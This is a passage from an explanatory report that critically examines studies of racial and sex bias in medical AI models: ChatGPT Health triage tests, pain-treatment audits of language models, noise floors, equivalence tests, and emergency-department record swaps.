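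That conclusion is too strong. If the direction of each difference were random, at least 21 of 32 would contradict the notes about 6% of the time. The result for Black patients is more convincing, because at least 12 of 15 would do so only about 2% of the time. But the tests reuse the same sentences and similar words, so they aren't independent, and both percentages are probably too low. The paper also reports 32 significant differences in most places but 17 where it describes its corrections for multiple comparisons. Even a real contradiction wouldn't show that the bias arose within the model, because ClinicalBERT could have learned it from general text before it was trained on hospital notes.

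The audit is more useful as a warning to developers that they have to test the model as well as check its training notes for stereotypes. Checking the notes would not have predicted this model's behaviour.

### What written explanations leave out

Doctors can ask a chatbot to explain its answer, but they can't see the calculation that produced it. The model generates the explanation like any other text, and the explanation doesn't have to match that calculation. Race can therefore affect a recommendation without appearing in the reasons given for it.

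An explanation can still reveal a problem, as when GPT-4o cited patients' identity or circumstances to justify extra mental health assessments in the audit of emergency cases. But its explanations in the study by Pendse and colleagues suggest a subtler problem. A doctor who reads that a Black man is "disruptive" might take the word as a description of his behaviour and accept it as a reason for the diagnosis. The doctor could spot the problem only by comparing this explanation with the one for a White man with the same symptoms, which doesn't use the word.

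A better test would start with pairs in which the model's answer changes reliably over many runs, then count how many explanations mention race. There is little evidence of this kind about race in medical answers. Even this test would miss some faults, because models usually explain what they recommend and not what they leave out. When ChatGPT omitted medication from its plan for a Black patient with ADHD, a doctor reading the plan would have seen nothing about medication to question.

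## ChatGPT Health: a test that found no significant racial difference

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, to a limited number of users on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a Mount Sinai team began asking it how urgently fictional patients needed care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reports that it under-triaged about half of the emergencies in the main test, rating them as less urgent than they were. The team also found no significant difference between Black and White patients, but this is not evidence that the product treats them alike.

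### Sixteen versions of every patient

The team wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They turned each into two vignettes, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and vital signs. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency room immediately. Three physicians used published guidelines to decide which answers were correct. Half of the vignettes had one correct answer, while the other half were borderline and had two neighbouring answers that were acceptable.

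The researchers then varied the patient's race (Black or White) and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport. Each of these four factors had two options, so each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers.

This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors, so each answer counts towards all four comparisons. The 16 versions of a vignette form eight pairs that differ only in race. Women, remarks and barriers are equally common among the Black and White versions, so none of them can explain an average racial gap. Changing one factor at a time would take 40 answers per vignette to compare eight answers with eight for every factor (8 controls, plus 8 altered versions for each of the four factors).

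The team used the public website and started a new conversation for every prompt. This tests the whole configuration that patients use, including features outside the model. One such feature, a banner with a suicide crisis line, appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, which a test of the model alone could not have shown. But outsiders can't choose the model version or its settings, and OpenAI can change both at any time. Using a website also limits how many answers a team can collect. Ramaswamy's team submitted each prompt once, so the study did not directly measure the noise floor. By contrast, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, put each of 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models ten times.

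### A gap of three answers

For clear cases, the researchers counted under-triage in the 14 vignettes that called for seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going to an emergency room. For borderline cases, they counted how often the product's answer differed from its baseline answer to the same vignette.

| Factor | Under-triage in clear urgent cases, without → with the factor | Shifts in borderline cases, without → with the factor |
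|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | 16 → 19 of 112 | 23 → 17 of 240 |
| Patient is a woman | 16 → 19 of 112 | 18 → 22 of 240 |
| Reassuring remark | 20 → 15 of 112 | 8 → 32 of 240 |
| Barrier to care | 19 → 16 of 112 | 17 → 23 of 240 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 14.3% of the White versions and 17.0% of the Black ones. The odds of under-triage are the number of under-triaged answers divided by the number of other answers, so the raw odds ratio is (19 ÷ 93) ÷ (16 ÷ 96), or 1.23. The paper reports 1.96 because its statistical model compares Black and White versions of the same vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged nobody in nine of the 14 vignettes and almost everybody in the two about asthma. These 11 vignettes provide little information about racial differences, so the estimate depends on the few in which the answer varied.

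The whole gap comes from one vignette. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of the eight Black versions and one of the eight White ones. Across all the other vignettes, it under-triaged 15 Black versions and 15 White ones. If the five ketoacidosis errors were spread at random across the 16 versions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time.

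The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, which is roughly the range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, and the statistical model's assumptions held, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. If ChatGPT Health under-triaged 14% of White patients, an odds ratio of 0.51 would mean that it under-triaged 8% of Black patients, and 7.53 would mean 55%. The study therefore can't rule out either equal treatment or an under-triage rate four times as high for Black patients.

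This is a problem of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 112 independent answers per group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true rates were about 14% and 30%. To have the same chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed, it would have needed about 2,900 answers per group. That gap would matter if it were real, because 27 more of every 1,000 Black patients with urgent illnesses would be told to wait too long.

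The paper also gives a p-value of 1.000 for race, after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies p-values to account for the number of tests and caps them at 1, so a value of 1.000 does not prove equality. The uncorrected value was 0.325.

### Why 960 answers are not 960 tests

In the peer review file that Nature Medicine published with the paper, one reviewer objected that ChatGPT Health "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its output. The reviewer is right. The 224 answers in the under-triage comparison came from seven scenarios, and 28 of the 35 under-triaged answers concerned the same asthma patient.

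Running a vignette in 16 versions gives a better estimate of the effect of race in that vignette, provided the answer varies, but no information about illnesses the team didn't include. The paper's statistical model allows some cases to be harder than others but assumes that race changes the odds by the same factor in all of them. GPT-4's diagnoses of sore throat showed that race can matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in others, so even the interval from 0.51 to 7.53 is probably too narrow as a guide to other illnesses. With the same number of answers, the team could have tested racial bias better by using more scenarios and fewer versions of each.

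The same reviewer worried that only four vignettes, covering two diseases, were clear emergencies. The researchers agreed the sample was small and added stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room for all 128 versions of these patients, half of whom were Black. This is good evidence that race doesn't much affect its advice in textbook emergencies. But these cases were chosen to be unmistakable, and earlier audits found race-dependent output mainly in uncertain ones.

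### White patients whose race the prompt left out

A Black patient's prompt included a description such as "I'm a 36-year-old Black man", while a White patient's prompt said only "I'm a 36-year-old man". The paper counts the second patient as White, but ChatGPT Health wasn't given his race. The study therefore compares patients described as Black with patients of unstated race, and it can't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race at all.

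The two effects could cancel out. Suppose that any mention of race makes the product's advice more urgent, while the word "Black" makes it less urgent. The study might then find no difference, even though a patient described as White would get more urgent advice than one described as Black. Adding versions that state "White" would have settled this, but would have required 480 more answers. The study also used only explicit labels, so it can't show what happens when a name or dialect suggests the patient's race.

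### What a reassuring remark did

In borderline cases, answers shifted less often for Black patients than for White ones (odds ratio 0.61, interval 0.27 to 1.36). A shift could be towards more or less urgent care, and both answers were usually acceptable, so the difference doesn't mean that White patients got worse advice. The count could also miss a bias against Black patients. They would be worse off if most of their 17 shifts were towards less urgent care and most of the 23 for White patients were towards more urgent care.

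The remark from family or friends raised the number of shifts from 8 to 32 (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6). The design could therefore detect a large effect in borderline cases, and race evidently had a much smaller effect than the remark. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that race had little effect. The direction of the remark's effect is less clear, since 21 of the 40 total shifts were towards less urgent care.

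The remark did not increase under-triage in clear cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that strong clinical signs protect a model from being swayed, but this doesn't hold for every model. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave two other models the 16 versions of the ketoacidosis vignette that omit laboratory results. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without the remark, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

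### "Resistance" to bias

In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that their result does not rule out clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients. They attribute the wide interval to "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". But in a revised passage for the paper, included in the same reply, they credit ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" found in general-purpose models.

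The passage's concession is right, but its claim of resistance goes too far. That claim would need an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The contrast with earlier research is also unjustified. In the preprint by Omar and colleagues, race changed urgency ratings by less than two percentage points, and the ChatGPT Health study by Ramaswamy's team could not have detected a difference that small. The preprint's largest effects were in mental health assessments for unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients, but the ChatGPT Health study didn't test those groups or decisions about those assessments.

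In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research at UCSF, Ranji wrote that the model "did not exhibit the biases" noted in other studies. That fairly describes the result of a significance test, but readers can easily miss the caveat, and a hospital manager might well take the statement as clearing the model of bias.

### OpenAI's objection and a retest on other models

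An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that patients normally answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required a single recommendation from a single prompt. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

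Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much this format matters. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 original vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. With patient-style messages, the rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they answered with one letter. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage fell into the 24–48 hour category. Many gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency room if a glucose reading was high.

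Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran these vignettes without varying race and didn't break down their other results by race, so their retest neither confirms nor contradicts the racial comparison. But it does cast doubt on which answers that comparison counted as errors, because the physician who audited a sample of the retest's answers disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency room. If that physician is right, 28 of the 35 "errors" in the comparison by race were acceptable advice.

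OpenAI's objection applies equally to the reassuring and the alarming results. Every patient got the same format, so the format alone can't create a racial gap, but it can hide one. In the retest, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A Black patient might get different questions, or less firm advice to go to hospital, even when the model's letter choice is the same.

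### A product that has since changed

According to the team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini in January. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when a patient may need urgent care. Physicians who compared its answers with those of older models and other physicians found that it missed fewer warning signs. In July, OpenAI began rolling out Health to all adult users in the United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Neither announcement gives results by race, and a racial gap could remain even if average performance improved.

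According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. The team released its prompts and answers, so other researchers can do the same. But an exact repeat of the January test would miss an important change in how ChatGPT uses medical records. Early users had to visit a separate space to get the full benefit of ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT can now draw on connected medical records in any conversation if the user allows it, so a patient's race, or a doctor's sceptical description of the patient, could reach the model without the patient typing it. A new audit would need test accounts with matched medical records as well as matched prompts.

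## Pain treatment, and telling bias from random variation

The ChatGPT Health test was too small to tell equal treatment from a large racial gap. Recent audits of pain treatment have made more progress on this problem. Pain is hard to audit because no scan or blood test measures it and doctors have long treated it unequally.

### Unequal treatment by doctors

Several studies of patients with broken bones show a racial gap in pain treatment. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites one in which emergency departments gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients, although both groups reported similar pain. *Race, Healthcare, and Health Disparities* cites another in which 50% of non-White patients and 70% of White patients received opioids, the strongest common painkillers.

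The problem also appears in recent data. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 4.7 million US ambulance encounters from 2019 to 2021. Among injured patients with high pain scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to get pain relief. Crews were also less likely to record a pain score for minority patients, so a model that uses these records may lack information about how much pain they were in. Evidence from primary care is more mixed. According to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, some national studies found that Black patients got fewer opioids there and others did not.

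Opioids are addictive, so part of the gap may come from doctors prescribing too many to White patients. But doctors also undertreat pain. In a study of cancer pain that Hoffman's team cites, 35% of minority patients and 50% of other patients got prescriptions that met World Health Organization guidelines.

Hoffman and colleagues investigated trainees' beliefs as a possible cause. They gave 222 White American medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, with one Black patient and one White patient. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment, which the researchers compared with the advice of ten experienced doctors. The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false. About half thought at least one false statement was possibly,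 probably or definitely true. A quarter of the residents accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin, which all four chatbots repeated in the 2023 test by Omiye's team.

Trainees with many false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and chose the right treatment for the Black patient 15 percentage points less often. Trainees with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no significant difference in treatment. Across all trainees, these opposite errors cancelled out, so the average ratings hid the bias and showed no significant racial gap. The study doesn't prove that the false beliefs caused the undertreatment.

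### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models also treat pain unequally. A clinician wrote 50 test cases in which the patient should get an opioid. The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT, eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They recorded the probability that the model would begin its answer with "No", rather than counting answers.

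With GPT-3, this probability averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men, the widest gap between any two groups. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 13 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. With GPT-2, Asian men were most often at a disadvantage instead.

Logé and colleagues say Black women were 7% more likely than White men to be refused pain relief. But GPT-3 would not have refused anyone, because the researchers used a setting that picks the most likely answer and the probability of "No" was always below 50%. If a product sampled its answers instead, it would refuse about 18 more Black women per 1,000 than White men.

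Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave Hoffman's cases and statements to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They simulated each trainee by giving the models that trainee's age, sex and year of training. Gemini Pro marked 24% of the false statements as true, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the real trainees. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race.

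They also report that Black patients were less likely to get a high pain rating when the rater accepted more false statements (odds ratio 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.64), and they conclude that models underestimate Black patients' pain in that situation. The result is weak evidence about models because the estimate combines them with the human trainees, who had already shown this pattern in 2016, and the published results don't include a separate estimate for each model.

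### The 24-configuration audit

Young and Matthews ran a much larger test in November 2026. They began with four small open models and six cases of their own, then gave those cases and the 50 Q-Pain cases to a wider set of models. In total, they collected 58,080 answers from 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some models ran both with and without reasoning. Each case had eight versions, each with a different patient, and the researchers compared the other seven patients with the White man.

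In a pilot, the first cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. This copying could have hidden a real bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

Different cues can lead to different conclusions, so the prompt stated the patient's race and sex in half of the test and suggested race only through a name in the other half. For their own cases, the researchers used two names per group. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. On average, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than that of the second White man, Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Baker's name, they might have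 reported a bias against White men.

The researchers also ran both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices software makes when it samples an answer. This helped less than they had hoped. Half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including all of those using reasoning or high reasoning effort. The same random choices probably no longer lead to similar text once two long chains of reasoning differ by a few words.

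Of the audit's 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study. A separate, less strict Holm correction treated each combination of configuration, set of cases, type of cue and outcome as its own family of seven tests. Six differences remained significant under this correction, and all of them favoured a Black patient, who was either given a higher pain rating or given opioids more often.

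The pain differences among those six were tiny, at 0.15 to 0.17 points out of 10, but the opioid differences were larger. With reasoning on, DeepSeek offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and Black women than to White men. That gap would matter if it is real, but it was statistically significant only under the less strict correction, so the finding needs repeating. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this explanation.

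### How close to equal

The audit also included equivalence tests, in which researchers choose a margin, calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. Suppose a model offers opioids to Black patients 2 percentage points less often, with an interval from 7 points less to 3 points more. This result would pass with a margin of 10 points. An interval from 12 points less to 8 points more would fail, even though the average difference is the same.

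Young and Matthews used margins of one point for pain ratings and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions. These are the results for the 50 Q-Pain cases, with 238 comparisons for each outcome:

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Smallest margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) | 0.253 points |
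| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose chosen | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

The pain ratings are strong evidence of equal treatment in these cases. The opioid results are less reassuring because they are consistent with a gap as large as 16.3 points, and even a 10-point gap would leave 100 more of every 1,000 Black patients without a drug they need. Still, 16.3 points is slightly below the 17- and 20-point gaps in the studies of broken bones. The six cases written for the audit were too few to rule out opioid gaps of about 20 points in the four small models.

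The audit has other limits. The researchers chose the margins after seeing their first results, which is weaker than setting them in advance. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. Decisions this easy are weak evidence about close calls, where earlier audits found most race-dependent output. The models also had to answer in a fixed format with a one-sentence explanation, which the researchers did not analyse.

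### When the same prompt gets two answers

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of a clinical agent that makes a series of decisions about triage, tests, admission and drugs. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of runs of the same case. With their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the runs differed in 8.7% of pairs. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. The prompt gave no criteria for when to urge caution, so part of the 17.9% may reflect a vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

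Always choosing the most likely token removed the disagreement in three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer, but did not remove it entirely in the fourth or in a model they accessed over the internet. This setting can also hide a small racial effect, as in the Q-Pain answers, or make it flip every answer if it moves a probability past 50%. Auditors therefore need to test with the settings that patients and doctors will use.

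It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the rest bias, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for the White version of a case with probability *p* and for the Black version with probability *q*. Two runs of the White version disagree when one says yes and the other no, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The Black version's floor is 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each version disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which can be rewritten as:

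expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*q* − *p*)²

With probabilities of 30% and 40%, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. Adding the square of the 0.10 gap, 0.01, gives an expected flip rate of 0.46. A difference of ten percentage points in treatment therefore raises the flip rate by only one point.

| Chance of an opioid, White version | Chance of an opioid, Black version | Noise floor, White version | Noise floor, Black version | Expected flip rate |
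|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 30% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 46% |
| 60% | 70% | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 58% |

In the third row, the flip rate is below the White version's floor even though the model treats the two patients differently. An auditor who measures only that floor could miss the difference.

In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. This does not prove equal treatment, because for a yes-or-no decision, a seven-point gap between identities in the chance of a yes, present in every case, would produce about the same difference (0.07² is 0.0049). The equivalence tests are much better evidence.

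A noise floor can also mislead when an audit covers more than two groups, because the highest and lowest of several random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. With six groups, normally distributed noise and no bias, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.25 times the expected difference between two repeated runs. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found a ratio of about 2.4, which an early draft of the paper treated as substantial bias.

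### Testing the direction

A flip rate doesn't show which patient got the better answer. Suppose an audit runs 400 different cases, once with a White patient and once with a Black patient, and the opioid decision differs in 40 pairs. The flip rate is 10%, which could easily be random variation. If the model offers opioids only to the White patient in 20 of those pairs and only to the Black patient in the other 20, the results show no sign of a consistent bias. If the split is 30 to 10 in favour of White patients, the model offers them opioids 5 percentage points more often overall.

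McNemar's test uses only the 40 pairs that differ. If race has no effect, each of them is equally likely to favour either patient. A split of 30 to 10 or more uneven, in either direction, would then occur only about 0.2% of the time. In the invented chest pain audit at the start of this report, ten pairs differed and split 8 to 2. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the audit would need more cases.

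The test assumes the pairs are independent, so they should come from different cases. It can also miss biases that run in opposite directions, as Hoffman's average did. If a model undertreats Black patients' kidney stones and overtreats their fractures, the pairs may split evenly. Auditors have to run each version of a case many times and examine the cases separately to find such a pattern.

### Larger differences between configurations

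In the pain audit, the choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race did. For the same White man, Gemma 3 12B chose the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B chose it in 93%. The clinician who wrote the Q-Pain cases recommended the low dose every time. The share of answers that fully matched this advice ranged from 5% to 85%, although a higher dose might be reasonable for some patients.

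The models' answers also changed with their settings. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek rate pain nearly 0.4 points higher but offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The researchers also ran Gemma 3 12B as a compressed copy on their own computer and as a fuller copy from an online provider. The online copy chose the high dose about 24 percentage points more often, though its pain ratings were almost the same. The two copies also ran with different software and prompt formats, so compression may not be the cause.

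These differences affect patients of every race, so they are not racial bias in themselves. They could cause a racial gap if hospitals with many Black patients used different configurations from other hospitals. Auditing each configuration separately would not detect that gap.

A model can order different care for the same patient when it is run again with the same settings. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models carry out 50 tasks five times each in a simulated records system. At a common sampling setting, one model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of those tasks, the clinical content differed, such as the dose or the substance to be tested.

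### How the audit itself changes the result

The way an audit asks its questions can affect its results as much as race does. A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) later tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name, and did not find this reversal. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases together. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In triage, ratings for Black and White names differed by 0.003 points on a five-point scale.

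The order of the cases did affect the rankings. Being first on the list raised a case by about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the data are not enough to show which effect was really larger.

When four copies of a case appeared together under names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness. When asked an open question about the purpose of each task, the models described 89% of the side-by-side racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the cases shown one at a time. That is encouraging for medical audits, which usually present one patient at a time. But when the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as a possible answer, the models chose it far more often, even for rankings in which race did not vary.

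Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their method could find bias by planting known gaps in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In a side test, job applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower because the researchers' schedule had given those names weaker applications. The gap disappeared when they distributed the applications evenly.

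Different tests can also rank the same models differently. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found little agreement about which were most biased. A hospital therefore can't rely on a single bias score to choose the fairest model.

### Which earlier findings hold up

Random variation most weakens studies that took one answer per version and interpreted individual changes, such as the psychiatric study in which Claude suggested guardianship. It also makes a flip rate hard to interpret without a noise floor. For example, Young and Matthews cite a study in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Since noise floors are as high as 23.7% in some models, most of those changes could be random.

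Results based on many repeated runs are less likely to reflect random variation. Chance can't plausibly explain the racial gap in GPT-4's sore throat diagnoses, although that result comes from one case and an old model. Chance also can't plausibly explain the large increases in mental health assessments for unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Omar's team also ran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. The preprint's small effects of race on urgency remain doubtful.

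Recommending an abandoned kidney formula is wrong for any patient, so random variation doesn't excuse a chatbot that does it. Random variation also doesn't affect the 2019 care algorithm, which always gave the same score for the same claims.

Random variation in sampled answers also doesn't explain GPT-3's bias in the Q-Pain cases, because Logé and colleagues measured the model's probabilities directly. Newer models may have lost this bias, but the 2026 audit doesn't show that they have. GPT-3's largest gap was only 1.8 percentage points, and for many of the newer configurations the audit's opioid results are too imprecise to rule out a gap that small.

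## Emergency triage tested on real patient records

The pain audits used invented cases, in which both patients in a pair get the same complete, tidy note. Real notes are often less complete for minority patients and can be more negative about them. Doctors can also judge how urgent an invented case should be, but only real records show which patients went on to need intensive care or died.

Four studies from 2026 used patient records from emergency departments. Most changed one detail at a time, as in paired prompts, and only one based its main test on what later happened to the patients.

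### Missed emergencies in two groups

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients whom a model rates as urgent. The under-triage rate is the share of them it rates as less urgent than they are. A model can be well calibrated, so that its ratings mean the same for both groups, and still do worse for one group on these two measures. In this invented example, a model rates 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, and "critically ill" means that they needed intensive care within a day:

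| Measure | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 200 | 100 |
| Rated urgent | 300 (180 critically ill) | 125 (75 critically ill) |
| Rated non-urgent | 700 (20 critically ill) | 875 (25 critically ill) |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Under-triage rate | 10% | 25% |
| Critically ill among those rated urgent | 60% | 60% |
| Critically ill among those rated non-urgent | 2.9% | 2.9% |

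The ratings are perfectly calibrated, but the model misses a quarter of critically ill Black patients and a tenth of critically ill White patients. This can happen when critical illness is less common in one group, perhaps because more of its members lack a regular doctor and come to the emergency department with minor problems.

Correcting the under-triage would upset the calibration. Suppose the model caught 90 of the 100 critically ill Black patients and, as before, 60% of the Black patients it rated urgent were critically ill. Of the 850 Black patients it would then rate non-urgent, 10 (1.2%) would be critically ill, compared with 2.9% of White patients with that rating. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when an outcome is more common in one group, such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases. In triage, equal sensitivity seems the better goal, because a missed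 emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary early examination.

Some papers divide the number of under-triaged patients by all patients instead of by the seriously ill ones. In the example, that gives 2% for White patients and 2.5% for Black patients, so a gap of 15 percentage points shrinks to half a point.

### Swapping sex in hospital records

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to level 5 (unlikely to need any tests or procedures). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether five models would assign the same level to a man and a woman with the same clinical details. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, between 2011 and 2019. The age, complaint, vital signs and medicines were real. The database contains no names,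 so they added a first name that suited the patient's sex and race, then made a second version of each case with the other sex and a new name.

They also ran every pair with the name, age and sex removed. The middle columns below follow from the flip rates and the ratio of flips in each direction:

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
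|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to sex more than random variation can explain, but the last column casts doubt on this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Once the name, age and sex are removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips are random, even though the researchers set the models to pick the most likely token. The column therefore gives a rough estimate of random variation, and these three models' flip rates for sex are barely higher, if at all. The estimate is rough because removing the age may itself make a model's answers more or less stable.

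The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the versions were identical. In chest pain cases, the split was 91 to 10, which is a serious fault because doctors already misdiagnose heart attacks more often in women. Nemotron changed its answer nearly four times as often as DeepSeek, but its flips almost balanced out. A hospital that looked only at flip rates would rightly avoid Nemotron for its randomness but might choose DeepSeek without noticing the bias.

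A calibration check would have missed DeepSeek's bias too. Among patients it placed in level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and the gap was no more than 1.3 percentage points at any level. Moving a few patients in every hundred up or down a level hardly changes the average patient in each level.

The study provides little evidence about racial bias, because each patient's race stayed the same in both versions. Among Hispanic patients, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the matching man 2.8 times as often as the reverse. The ratio was 2.1 for White patients and 1.9 for Black patients. If Hispanic patients were as common in the test as in the hospital, their ratio comes from only about 100 cases in which the rating changed with the patient's sex, so chance could explain the difference. Even a real difference would show only that sex matters more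 in some racial groups, not that the model gives one race worse care than another.

### Swapping race

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) varied race as well as sex. The researchers took the records of 190 patients from a public sample of the same Boston database and wrote 12 versions of each record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then assigned severity levels.

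Most of the differences were in the opposite direction to the familiar prejudice. Five of the seven models rated Black men as more urgent on average than White men. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, with an average level of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men, where a lower number means more urgent. Lee and colleagues describe White men as the least prioritised group across all the models, but in their own figures this was true of only two models, with a tie in a third.

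The gap of two-thirds of a level may also be inflated, because GPT-4o mini's averages appear to cover only 65 of the 190 patients. Levels are whole numbers, so an average over 190 patients has to be a multiple of 1/190, but the model's averages are all multiples of 1/65. If the other 125 patients are missing because their level never changed, the gap across all 190 would be about 0.23 of a level.

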